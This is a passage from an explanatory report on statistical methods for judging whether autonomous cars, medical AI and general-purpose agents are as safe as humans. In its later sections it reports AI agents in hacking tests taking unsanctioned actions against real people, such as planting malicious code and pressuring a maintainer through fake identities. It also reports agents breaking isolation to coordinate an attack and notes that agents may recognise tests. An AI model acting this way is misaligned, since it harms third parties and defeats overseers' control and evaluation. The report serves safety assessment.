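The initial confidence is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier projects. Someone who started with no opinion of the method should give the next project a probability of success of

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Reaching 90% confidence takes eight successes out of eight. For the car, each success would have to be a comparable system already known to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and there are none. The confidence would have to come from another source, such as the simple backup system mentioned earlier.

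The operating record also has to be detailed enough to show how the system failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* examines a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log shows only that the monitor failed, even an analysis meant to be cautious can produce too much confidence.

### How much an old record is worth

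A software update makes a partly new system, and a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure that the repair caused. They also cite evidence that some large programs stop improving after many repairs, because each further repair is as likely to do harm as good.

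An assessor who trusts the developer's checks can carry over some of the confidence in the old version to the new one. Suppose the record gives 95% confidence that the old version is as safe as people, and the checks give 90% confidence that the update is no worse. In the least favourable case, the 5% and 10% doubts add up to 15%, which leaves 85% confidence that the new version is as safe as people. Ten successive updates with a 1% doubt about each would also reduce confidence from 95% to 85% in that case.

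Insurers have a similar problem when a customer's own record is short. They use credibility weighting, which blends that record with the average for similar customers:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate, where *Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the exposure in the customer's own record, and *K* is the exposure at which that record gets half the weight. *K* is small when customers really differ, and large when each customer's rate fluctuates a lot.

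*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 preprint by Jang, applies this to cities. It uses 648 reported Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.59 overall. Phoenix's own record gets a weight of 0.46, which raises its estimate to 4.37. Austin has less than a sixth of Phoenix's mileage, so its record gets a weight of only 0.12. The weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles.

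That *K* is probably much too large. If a city's rate fluctuated only by chance, the same city totals would give a *K* of less than a million miles, and Austin's own record would get a weight of about 0.9. Jang estimated the fluctuation by dividing each city's record into software versions and quarters. In a related model in the preprint, the main version's crash rate is about 14 times that of either of the others, which is hard to believe of successive releases of one product. The mileage came from Waymo's totals for each city, and dividing those miles wrongly between versions could produce both the large *K* and the 14-fold difference.

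The predictions for new cities have a similar problem. The median estimates for Miami, Denver and Boston range from 0.68 to 1.18 crashes per million miles, but all four observed cities had at least 2.9. Insurers shouldn't use these figures to set prices, nor should regulators accept them as evidence of safety. The preprint does show that crash rates differ between cities. A model that assumed one rate everywhere predicted a left-out city's record far worse than models that let the rates vary.

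Discounting old miles is still useful. Suppose a new Waymo release drives 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had 2.1 such crashes over that distance, so the record alone isn't enough to show that the release is safer. In Waymo's earlier driving, there were about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 55. If an assessor counts each old mile as a fiftieth of a new one, the combined record has 0.06 crashes against an expected 3.2, which is just enough for the 95% upper bound on the rate ratio to fall below 1. An advantage as large as Waymo's can therefore be shown even after a very heavy discount, though a small one couldn't.

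Discounting evidence from earlier releases works when updates make the software slightly better or worse, but it is less reliable when a rare update introduces a severe fault. If 1% of releases are 100 times as dangerous as the rest, they roughly double the average harm, yet a long record of releases may not include one.

Freeway driving is an even larger change because speeds are higher and the hazards are different. The human death rate on interstate highways is roughly half the national rate. By the rule of three, showing that the car matches it would take about 570 million freeway miles without a death. Miles on city streets may show that the car detects other vehicles well, but they are poor evidence of how it handles a stopped lorry at 65 miles per hour.

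### One fault in every car

The Poisson model assumes that accidents are independent. This is roughly true of human drivers, because one person's mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. But the vehicles in an autonomous fleet share software and maps, so a single fault can cause many accidents at once.

Clustered accidents provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The earlier fleet injured 36 people where human drivers would have injured 40. The table shows how the upper bound rises if those injuries came in groups with a shared cause, counting each group as one independent event.

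| Injuries per event | Independent events | 95% upper bound on the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.57 |
| 12 | 3 | 2.33 |

The estimated ratio is 0.9 in every row, but the fleet stays within a 20% margin only if the injuries are independent. If they occur in groups of 12, the fleet could be more than twice as dangerous as people. Analysts can correct for this if they know which accidents share a cause. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers an alternative to assuming independence.

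A shared fault that hasn't yet caused an accident is harder to allow for. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars injures 150 people a year where human drivers would injure 800, a reduction of 81%, but each year there is also a 10% chance of a faulty update that injures 3,000 people before anyone can stop it. Such updates would add an average of 300 injuries a year, so the long-run reduction is only 44%. But there is a 73% chance that the fleet goes three years without one, in which case its record would show a reduction of 81%.

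A fleet-wide failure is a single event however many cars it affects, so the relevant exposure is the number of years or software releases, not miles, and adding cars doesn't increase it. After three years without such a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one a year. Lowering the bound to one in ten years would take 30 years without a failure, unless engineers can show in some other way that the fault is unlikely or that they would catch it in time. Releasing each update to a few cars first can help them catch a fault, but not one that appears only in unusual situations.

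Construction zones, the subject of a Waymo recall in 2026, are one such situation. They can change a familiar street overnight, so a car may leave the conditions its record covers without entering a new city or getting new software. If 0.5% of the fleet's 200 million miles were driven in such zones, only 1 million of those miles are relevant.

The same arithmetic applies to a repair. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month. If 0.5% of those miles were in construction zones, that would be 85,000 miles a month. If a fault caused one failure per 100,000 construction-zone miles, it would take 300,000 such miles without a failure, or about three and a half months, to show with 95% confidence that the repair had lowered the failure rate. This assumes Waymo doesn't change the relevant software again in the meantime.

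## How does medicine test whether an autonomous system matches clinicians?

Medical researchers need to borrow evidence less than researchers who test self-driving cars, because the mistakes they study are far more common than fatal crashes and they can grade every case. The system and a doctor can also judge the same patient, whereas only one driver handles a given situation on a real road.

### How many cases a comparison needs

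For error rates, researchers often state the non-inferiority margin in percentage points. Suppose the system and the doctors both make serious errors in a share *p* of cases, and the researchers want to rule out an excess of *d* or more. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, each group needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The bracket is the one from the crash calculations, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the difference between the groups varies by chance.

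| Serious errors in both groups | Margin | Cases per group | Errors expected per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 1,470 | 73 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 23,500 | 1,170 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 49,000 | 49 |

A hospital could collect 1,470 cases quickly, but the number is small partly because the margin is generous. Adding 2 percentage points to a 5% error rate allows up to 40% more serious errors. The second row allows only 10% more, as in the driving examples, and needs 16 times as many cases. The third row shows that medicine loses its sample-size advantage over driving when the error is rare, even with a margin that allows 50% more errors.

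### Two judgements on the same patient

In a paired design, the system and a doctor judge the same patients, so difficult patients can't end up in one group by chance. Patients whom both judge correctly, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Only the share *q* on whom exactly one of them errs adds to the uncertainty:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *q* / *d*²

If the system and the clinicians each err in 5% of cases and the margin is 2 percentage points, a study with separate groups needs 2,940 patients in total. A paired study needs 1,470 if their errors are independent, which makes *q* 9.5%. If both make the same mistake in 3% of cases and each errs alone in another 2%, *q* falls to 4% and the paired study needs only about 620. Shared errors therefore reduce the number of patients needed for a comparison, although they also make a second detector nearly useless as a backup.

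Researchers can compare the system's judgement with a clinician's on the same patient, but they cannot compare outcomes this way because a patient can follow only one treatment plan. To compare harms that appear months later, they usually have to assign patients at random to the system or to clinicians.

### IDx-DR and its fixed targets

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Staff with four hours of training took the photographs. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these to establish the right answer.

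The researchers had to show that the system's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, was above 75%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, had to be above 77.5%. They tested each at a one-sided 2.5% significance level. They planned for at least 149 diseased patients, and midway through the study they recruited people with poor blood-sugar control to find enough patients with the disease.

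| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Limit tested | Published "superiority endpoint" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues say the system exceeded both endpoints. For sensitivity, only the estimate exceeded the 85% endpoint, and the interval extends below it. The trial did establish a sensitivity above 75%. This conclusion holds even if the system was wrong about all forty participants who had no complete grading from the reading centre, in which case the lower end of the interval would be 76.7%.

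But no doctor examined the same patients, so the trial tested IDx-DR against a fixed limit. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. IDx-DR's sensitivity looks higher than all three, but those studies used other patients, and the wide range makes them a weak human benchmark. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless authorized the system in 2018, partly because of this trial. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) also used a reading centre as the standard, in three studies of another autonomous eye test with more than 1,200 patients.

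### MASAI and the cancers that screening missed

The Swedish MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result but before the next appointment. Researchers couldn't measure this rate with a paired design, because if either reading led to a recall, doctors would find the cancer and nobody would learn whether the other reading alone would have missed it.

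At an interim check of 80,033 women, radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the control group. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the difference was just short of significance, and the researchers reported it as evidence that detection hadn't declined. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives later results. Detection was 29% higher with the software, and radiologists had 44% less to read. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but the difference wasn't significant. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

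These figures imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women with ordinary reading and 1.6 with the software. In a trial of roughly MASAI's size, with 50,000 women in each group, that is about 92 cancers with ordinary reading and 81 with the software. The 95% interval for the ratio of the software rate to the ordinary rate would run from about 0.65 to 1.19. The trial would therefore rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers with the software but not a 10% increase, and it wouldn't show that the software reduces them.

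The MASAI trial is good evidence for radiologists working with software, but it didn't test software working alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sorted the examinations and supported the people reading them. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram and could notice a cancer that the software had scored as low risk, so removing that radiologist would require a new trial.

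The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). Interval cancers take months or years to appear, so by the time a trial has counted them, hospitals will often have replaced the software it tested.

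### Language models and 101 physicians

Open-ended medical advice is harder to grade than the reading of a scan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 cases adapted from real requests from doctors to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. An answer could be wrong by including a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one.

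Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Tools that search medical literature before answering had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

In a randomized part of the study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chatbot and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still below leading models working alone.

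Wu and colleagues compared overall scores and didn't set a non-inferiority margin for severe errors. The score combines harms of different severity, counting one severe error as much as 24 mild ones. They chose these weights because the weights kept the ranking of the models stable, not because patients would accept that trade-off. A model can therefore outscore physicians and still make more severe errors.

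The physicians wrote only 202 plans without AI. If 10% of those contained a severe error, the smallest margin that a comparison with 202 plans from a model could support would be about 7 percentage points. The models' error rates are also less certain than they would be with 1,100 independent cases, because the benchmark's 1,100 tasks are 100 cases in 11 versions each. A model's results on different versions of a case are similar, so by the correlations Wu and colleagues report, the tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases.

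Experts also disagree about the right answer. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed, and otherwise moved it down a level. This avoids exaggerating the danger, but it understates a severe error that one rater failed to recognize. They also used a language model to grade the plans. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but neither is consistent enough to establish a difference of a few errors per thousand.

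### Where the margin comes from

Drug regulators justify a margin in two steps. They first use past trials to estimate how much better the standard treatment is than a placebo, taking the cautious end of the confidence interval. The margin can't be larger than this benefit, because a new drug that loses all of it may be no better than a placebo. Regulators then decide how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up, often at most half, in exchange for something like fewer side effects.

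For medical advice, the first step can produce a very loose margin. Suppose physicians risk severe harm in 10% of Wu and colleagues' cases. Doing nothing risks it in 37%, so the physicians' advice has a benefit of 27 points, and keeping half of that benefit gives a margin of 13.5 points. A system that risked severe harm in 20% of cases, twice the physicians' rate, could pass. To support a claim that a system is as safe as a doctor, the margin has to be set mainly by the second step.

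Practical limits also affect the choice. Abràmoff and colleagues say their figures of 85% and 82.5% reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. The number of patients a company can recruit does not affect how much eye disease a test can safely miss.

### Trials that can't detect a bad system

A non-inferiority trial also needs assay sensitivity, which is the ability to detect a bad treatment. Careless measurement can help the company in such a trial by hiding its treatment's disadvantage, whereas in a superiority trial it usually hides the advantage the company wants to show.

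Suppose doctors make serious errors in 5% of cases and a system makes them in 9%. The system should fail a test that allows it an error rate at most 2 percentage points above the doctors'. But if the graders notice only a quarter of the errors, they will record 1.25% for the doctors and 2.25% for the system. With 1,470 cases in each group, the system will pass about two-thirds of the time. Collecting more cases makes it more likely to pass, because the recorded difference is only about 1 point and a larger sample estimates that difference more precisely.

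The IDx-DR studies show how much a system's measured sensitivity depends on the grading it is compared with. In a laboratory study of a nearly identical system, experts graded the same flat photographs that the software used, and the software's sensitivity was 97%. In the trial, the reading centre graded images that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and sensitivity fell to 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues also attribute the fall to poorer photographs and a less selected group of patients. But experts who grade only the images the software uses will tend to miss the same disease, so comparing the software with them will overstate its accuracy.

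Researchers can test for assay sensitivity by including an option that should score poorly. Wu and colleagues' "Do Nothing" option is one example, and it scored worse than every model. A stricter check would add known errors to some of the doctors' plans and count how many the graders find.

The human group has to perform normally too. Wu and colleagues suggest that generalists may not see all the counselling and follow-up in the scoring guide as their job. If so, the guide makes them look more dangerous than they are, which would make them easier for a system to match.

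### Utah's first 250 prescriptions

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing software that renews prescriptions. The software asks patients about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health, then approves a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, and it cannot renew controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. Physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it does, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase stricter. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its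 own 250 filled prescriptions, and the state must approve the move to the second phase.

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error put an upper confidence bound of 1.2% on the serious error rate. Software that makes a serious error in 1% of renewals has an 8% chance of completing 250 without one. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 renewals without a serious error. If there were nine medication groups, the new rule would require 2,250 renewals. With no serious errors, the overall bound would fall to 0.13%, but the bound for each group would still be 1.2%.

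Under the original plan, a second phase with no errors would lower the bound to 0.24%, because physicians would have checked 1,250 patients in total. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. If it checked 100 of the phase's 1,000 patients and found no errors, the bound would be about 0.86%.

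Whether any of these bounds is low enough depends on how often doctors make serious errors when they renew prescriptions, and the agreement doesn't give that rate. It lists how often physicians agree with the software as a measure of success but sets no minimum. Utah's newer pilots, in which software also recommends treatment, require at least 95% agreement.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The second figure favors the software because only one of the two has to approve. If each physician independently has a 50% chance of spotting a dangerous renewal, at least one of them will approve it 75% of the time. The physicians also relied on information that the software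 had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about.

The State of Utah reports in slides that clinicians agree with Doctronic's software as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible comparison when experts disagree, but equal agreement rates don't mean equal harm, since two doctors may disagree about whether to order a blood test first, while the software may overlook a dangerous drug interaction. The state says that the disagreements so far generally carried mild risks. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, so it is important that the state has started an independent evaluation.

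In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the state's finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care".

Physician review is a good reason to think that patients in the first phase are safe, but it makes their outcomes poor evidence about the second phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but a physician had approved every prescription, so the record describes the software and the physician together. The relevant evidence for unsupervised use is what the software recommended before anyone corrected it. Ideally, physicians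 would decide each case without seeing that recommendation, since people tend to accept a computer's answer. A separate panel would then grade both decisions, which would also provide the missing human benchmark.

### Dangerous errors behind a good average

A system can have a lower error rate than doctors and still cause more deaths. Suppose doctors make errors in 5% of cases and 1 in 100 of those errors is fatal, while a system makes errors in 4% of cases and 1 in 20 is fatal. The system causes 200 deaths per 100,000 cases, compared with 50 for the doctors. In a trial with 1,470 cases per group and a margin of 2 percentage points on the overall error rate, the system would pass 99% of the time. Only about three of its errors in the trial would be fatal, too few to reliably show that it causes more deaths than the doctors. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 6,900 cases per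 group.

IDx-DR's trial had the same difficulty with its most serious cases. The system flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease, but a system that missed 17% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of flagging all 16.

Rare drug combinations are a particular danger in prescribing. If one patient in 1,000 takes two drugs that the software wrongly treats as compatible, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients takes both. This would be a common-cause failure, affecting every patient with that combination. Random checks in the third phase would be slow to reveal rare errors. If an error occurred once in 10,000 renewals and physicians reviewed 10% of renewals, they would see it on average once in every 100,000 renewals. Pharmacists might catch some of these errors earlier, and Doctronic could find others by testing the software on invented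 patients who take combinations known to be dangerous.

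## Can the same comparison be made for general-purpose AI agents?

A medical trial gives the software and the doctors the same job, so their errors are comparable. A general-purpose agent has no fixed job, since one model may answer a company's emails, rewrite its code and book its flights. To compare it with people, researchers need a unit of exposure, a definition of harm, the rate at which people cause that harm in the same work, and a representative sample of tasks. They also need to know whether the agent's failures are independent.

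The arithmetic is the same as for cars. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious incident, such as deleting a customer's records or leaking a password. By the rule of three, the upper confidence bound on its incident rate is 3 in 10,000. If employees cause one such incident per million tasks, that bound is 300 times the human rate. The agent would have to complete about 3 million tasks without an incident to lower the bound to the human rate. At 10,000 tasks a day, this would take 300 days, and the developer may well replace the model before then.

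Even an agent ten times safer than the employees would have only a 74% chance of completing 3 million tasks without an incident. Reviewers also have to check the work, and if they notice only half of the serious incidents, the agent must complete 6 million tasks with none reported.

### Tasks, hours or actions

The choice of unit can reverse the result. In a hypothetical example, an employee makes one serious error per 2,000 tasks, and each task takes an hour and ten actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. An agent makes one serious error per 1,000 tasks, and each task takes it six minutes and 50 actions. The agent's rate of serious errors is twice the employee's per task and 20 times the employee's per hour, but 60% lower per action.

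| Unit of exposure | Employee's error rate | Agent's error rate | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 per 2,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 2 |
| Hour | 1 per 2,000 | 1 per 100 | 20 |
| Action | 1 per 20,000 | 1 per 50,000 | 0.4 |

Tasks are the most sensible unit of exposure, because an employer wants a certain amount of work done with as little harm as possible. Measuring harm per hour makes an agent look worse for working fast, and measuring it per action makes an agent look better for taking unnecessary steps. Jiang and Colditz propose counting completed tasks, but that would exclude a task in which the agent wrecks a database and never finishes the job, so the count should include every task assigned. An assignment should count once even if it launches dozens of copies of the agent.

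### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

Harm is also harder to define for an agent than for a car. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

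Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 8% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, so the observed rate of harm in the same runs is zero, with an upper bound of about 2.4%. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded. The attempts are best treated as a surrogate measure, like near misses on the road. Estimating the rate of harm from them would require knowing how often such attempts succeed.

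The 8% also averages over models with very different results. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs in total (21%, with an interval from 10% to 36%). One came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%, interval 0.1% to 15%). The other five models had none in 44 runs combined.

These figures don't predict what happens in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents internet access and disabled the filters that normally block hacking. It didn't tell them to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The intervals are also probably too narrow. They were calculated as if the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

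AISI gives no rate for human testers, but for behaviour this common, a human comparison wouldn't have to be large. If professional testers made 122 attempts under the same instructions and never took unsanctioned action, a difference that large between them and the AI agents would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

### Human rates of error and misconduct

Serious incidents at work are presumably much rarer, so a human benchmark for them takes a lot of data. Estimating their rate to within 20% takes 96 incidents, the same number as for a death rate. At one incident per million tasks, observing that many would take 96 million tasks, or a year's work for 22,000 employees who each do 20 tasks a day.

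The employees should have the same access and supervision as the agent. A junior clerk who needs a manager's approval for every payment can't cause much loss, so the clerk's record is a poor benchmark for an agent that can make payments alone. People also conceal misconduct, while an agent's actions usually go into a log. As with robotaxis, comparing the two records without correcting for this difference could make the agent look worse.

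Researchers who test what models can do have begun to set standards for human comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the model's. If they have no human comparison, they should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible and give another reference point, such as expert judgement.

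*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but they gave many others inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

Better reporting would make a human baseline easier to judge, but a baseline large enough to compare test scores can be far too small to measure rare harm. If 50 people do 20 tasks each without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3 in 1,000 tasks, or 3,000 times the assumed rate of one per million. The participants would also know that researchers were watching and would probably be more careful than usual. Rates of rare misconduct therefore have to come from workplace records.

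### The mix of tasks

An agent's overall rate depends on how often each kind of task comes up. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 8% of impossible tasks and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and 1% of the tasks it receives in real use are impossible. Its overall rate is

0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.09%

A test in which half the tasks are impossible would give a rate of 4%, about 45 times too high, while a test with no impossible tasks would give 0.01%, nine times too low.

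Evaluators could correct either test by reweighting the results, as Waymo does for different parts of a city. They would need to know the real mix of tasks, which changes whenever customers find new uses for the agent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a checklist for reporting AI tests that covers where the test items came from and how representative they are. A developer could also draw its test tasks at random from real assignments, if its customers allow it.

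### One failure or 700

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

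The estimated failure rate depends on whether the attack is counted as 700 failures or one. The table assumes for illustration that there were 20,000 agents and that OpenAI had run 50 similar tests, with no such attack in the other 49.

| What counts as a failure | Count and exposure | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent that joined | 700 in 20,000 agents | 3.5% | 3.2% to 3.8% |
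| The whole attack | 1 in 20,000 agents | 0.005% | 0.0001% to 0.03% |
| The whole attack | 1 in 50 tests | 2% | 0.05% to 11% |

The interval in the top row is far too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 700 agents had failed independently. They were exchanging messages, and most of the activity came from copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that this was an unreleased internal model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Another test of the same size might produce no attackers or several thousand.

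Counting one failure in 20,000 agents is misleading for a different reason, because doubling the number of agents would halve the estimated rate even though it would give them more chances to find each other. The attack was a common-cause failure, so the relevant exposure is the number of tests, and one event in 50 tests gives a very wide interval for the failure rate. A matching human benchmark would be organised frauds per company per year, not errors per employee.

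The number of agents involved affects aggregate risk only if it changes how much harm they do. In this case it probably did, because METR found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone. Tests of single agents therefore can't show how much harm a large group might do.

### Arguing that an agent is no worse than people

Developers can present whatever evidence they have in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues propose a safety case pattern for situations where nobody knows the right answer. In this pattern, the developer claims that the system is at least as safe as an accepted alternative, such as a human team, and supports the claim with a non-inferiority test.

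A review of 112 studies found that such comparisons often name a baseline without giving a numerical threshold or any evidence that the baseline itself was safe. At most about a tenth of the studies linked their safety claims to monitoring after release.

Lee and colleagues' own example has a similar weakness. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and in a pilot an AI model replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the mixed pairs are no worse, using a threshold of 5%.

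That 5% threshold is larger than the human pairs' rate of 3%. The paper compares it with the difference between the two rates (−0.2%) in one place and with the mixed pairs' rate (2.8%) in another, so it is unclear which one the threshold limits. If it limits the difference, the mixed pairs could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still pass. If it limits their rate, they could be inconsistent 5% of the time, two-thirds more often than the human pairs.

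If the figures are shares of 200 separate cases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a doubling of inconsistency. Ruling out a 10% increase in inconsistency would take about 40,000 cases per group, or fewer if both kinds of pair tended to disagree about the same bids. Consistency is also only a proxy for safety, since two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier.

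### A fixed limit and a statistical certificate

Instead of comparing the system with a human, an authority could set an absolute limit on its probability of failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to do this. First, the authority publishes the limit and the range of inputs it applies to. Then the developer uses a statistical tool called RoMA to calculate an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is within the limit.

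RoMA tests a neural network that sorts inputs into categories, such as pictures of cats and trucks. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the procedure:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, none of them changed by more than an agreed amount.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong category.
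3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and check again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
4. From the curve's mean and standard deviation, calculate how often the score would exceed a chosen threshold.

In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 altered copies of an image. The scores had a mean of 49.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. A threshold of 60% was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so a random alteration would cause a confident mistake about 4% of the time. An extension called gRoMA repeats the procedure for many inputs in a category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

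RoMA uses a bell curve to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, so the estimate is reliable only if the scores follow that curve closely. Before rescaling, the scores followed a bell curve for fewer than 13% of Levy and Katz's 10,000 test images. With rescaling, the method gave a result for 82% of images in one experiment and 90% in another. The reported averages exclude the remaining images, which could be more or less prone to failure than those included.

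The assumption matters most for very rare failures. Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours, borrowed from aviation. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 scores usually lies a little over three above it. If the true curve had slightly fatter tails (Student's *t* distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), the failure rate at six standard deviations would be about 400 times higher. A check on 1,000 scores would usually miss the difference.

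Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models often fail the bell-curve check when the alterations are typing errors. RoMA's estimates can still be accurate. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) checked them against a complete count of 1,821 sentences with typing errors. For two models, RoMA estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of the errors were harmless, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. But these models failed about 6% of the time, so the test provides little evidence of RoMA's accuracy for failures that happen once in a million inputs.

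The margin that gRoMA adds creates another difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*d*²)

inputs to keep the sampling error below *d* with confidence 1 − *α*. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use it to plan a test for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the answer. Treating the limit as a chance per input, it is 2.3 billion billion inputs, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. Simply counting failures would take 4.6 billion inputs with none. They do warn that the inequality is very conservative, and their braking example reports no measured result.

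RoMA is an even poorer fit for agents. It needs a single answer with a confidence score, but an agent may cause harm through a sequence of fifty actions that each look reasonable. Levy and Perl leave general-purpose models as an open problem. Their first stage, in which an authority publishes a limit, is still useful for agents because the developer can't adjust that limit afterwards. Laws such as the EU AI Act don't yet contain a limit of this kind.

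### Agents that recognise tests, and people who attack them

All these methods can still be valid when an agent's failures aren't random, because the randomness comes from sampling the tasks. If software always fails on the same one task in 1,000, its failure rate is 0.1%, and a random sample of real tasks will measure that rate correctly. Non-random failure is a common objection to these methods, and it is much stronger when the agent behaves differently in tests or when somebody chooses its inputs to make it fail.

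Suppose an agent recognises a share *g* of its test tasks and never misbehaves in those. After *n* clean tasks, the upper bound on its rate in real use is

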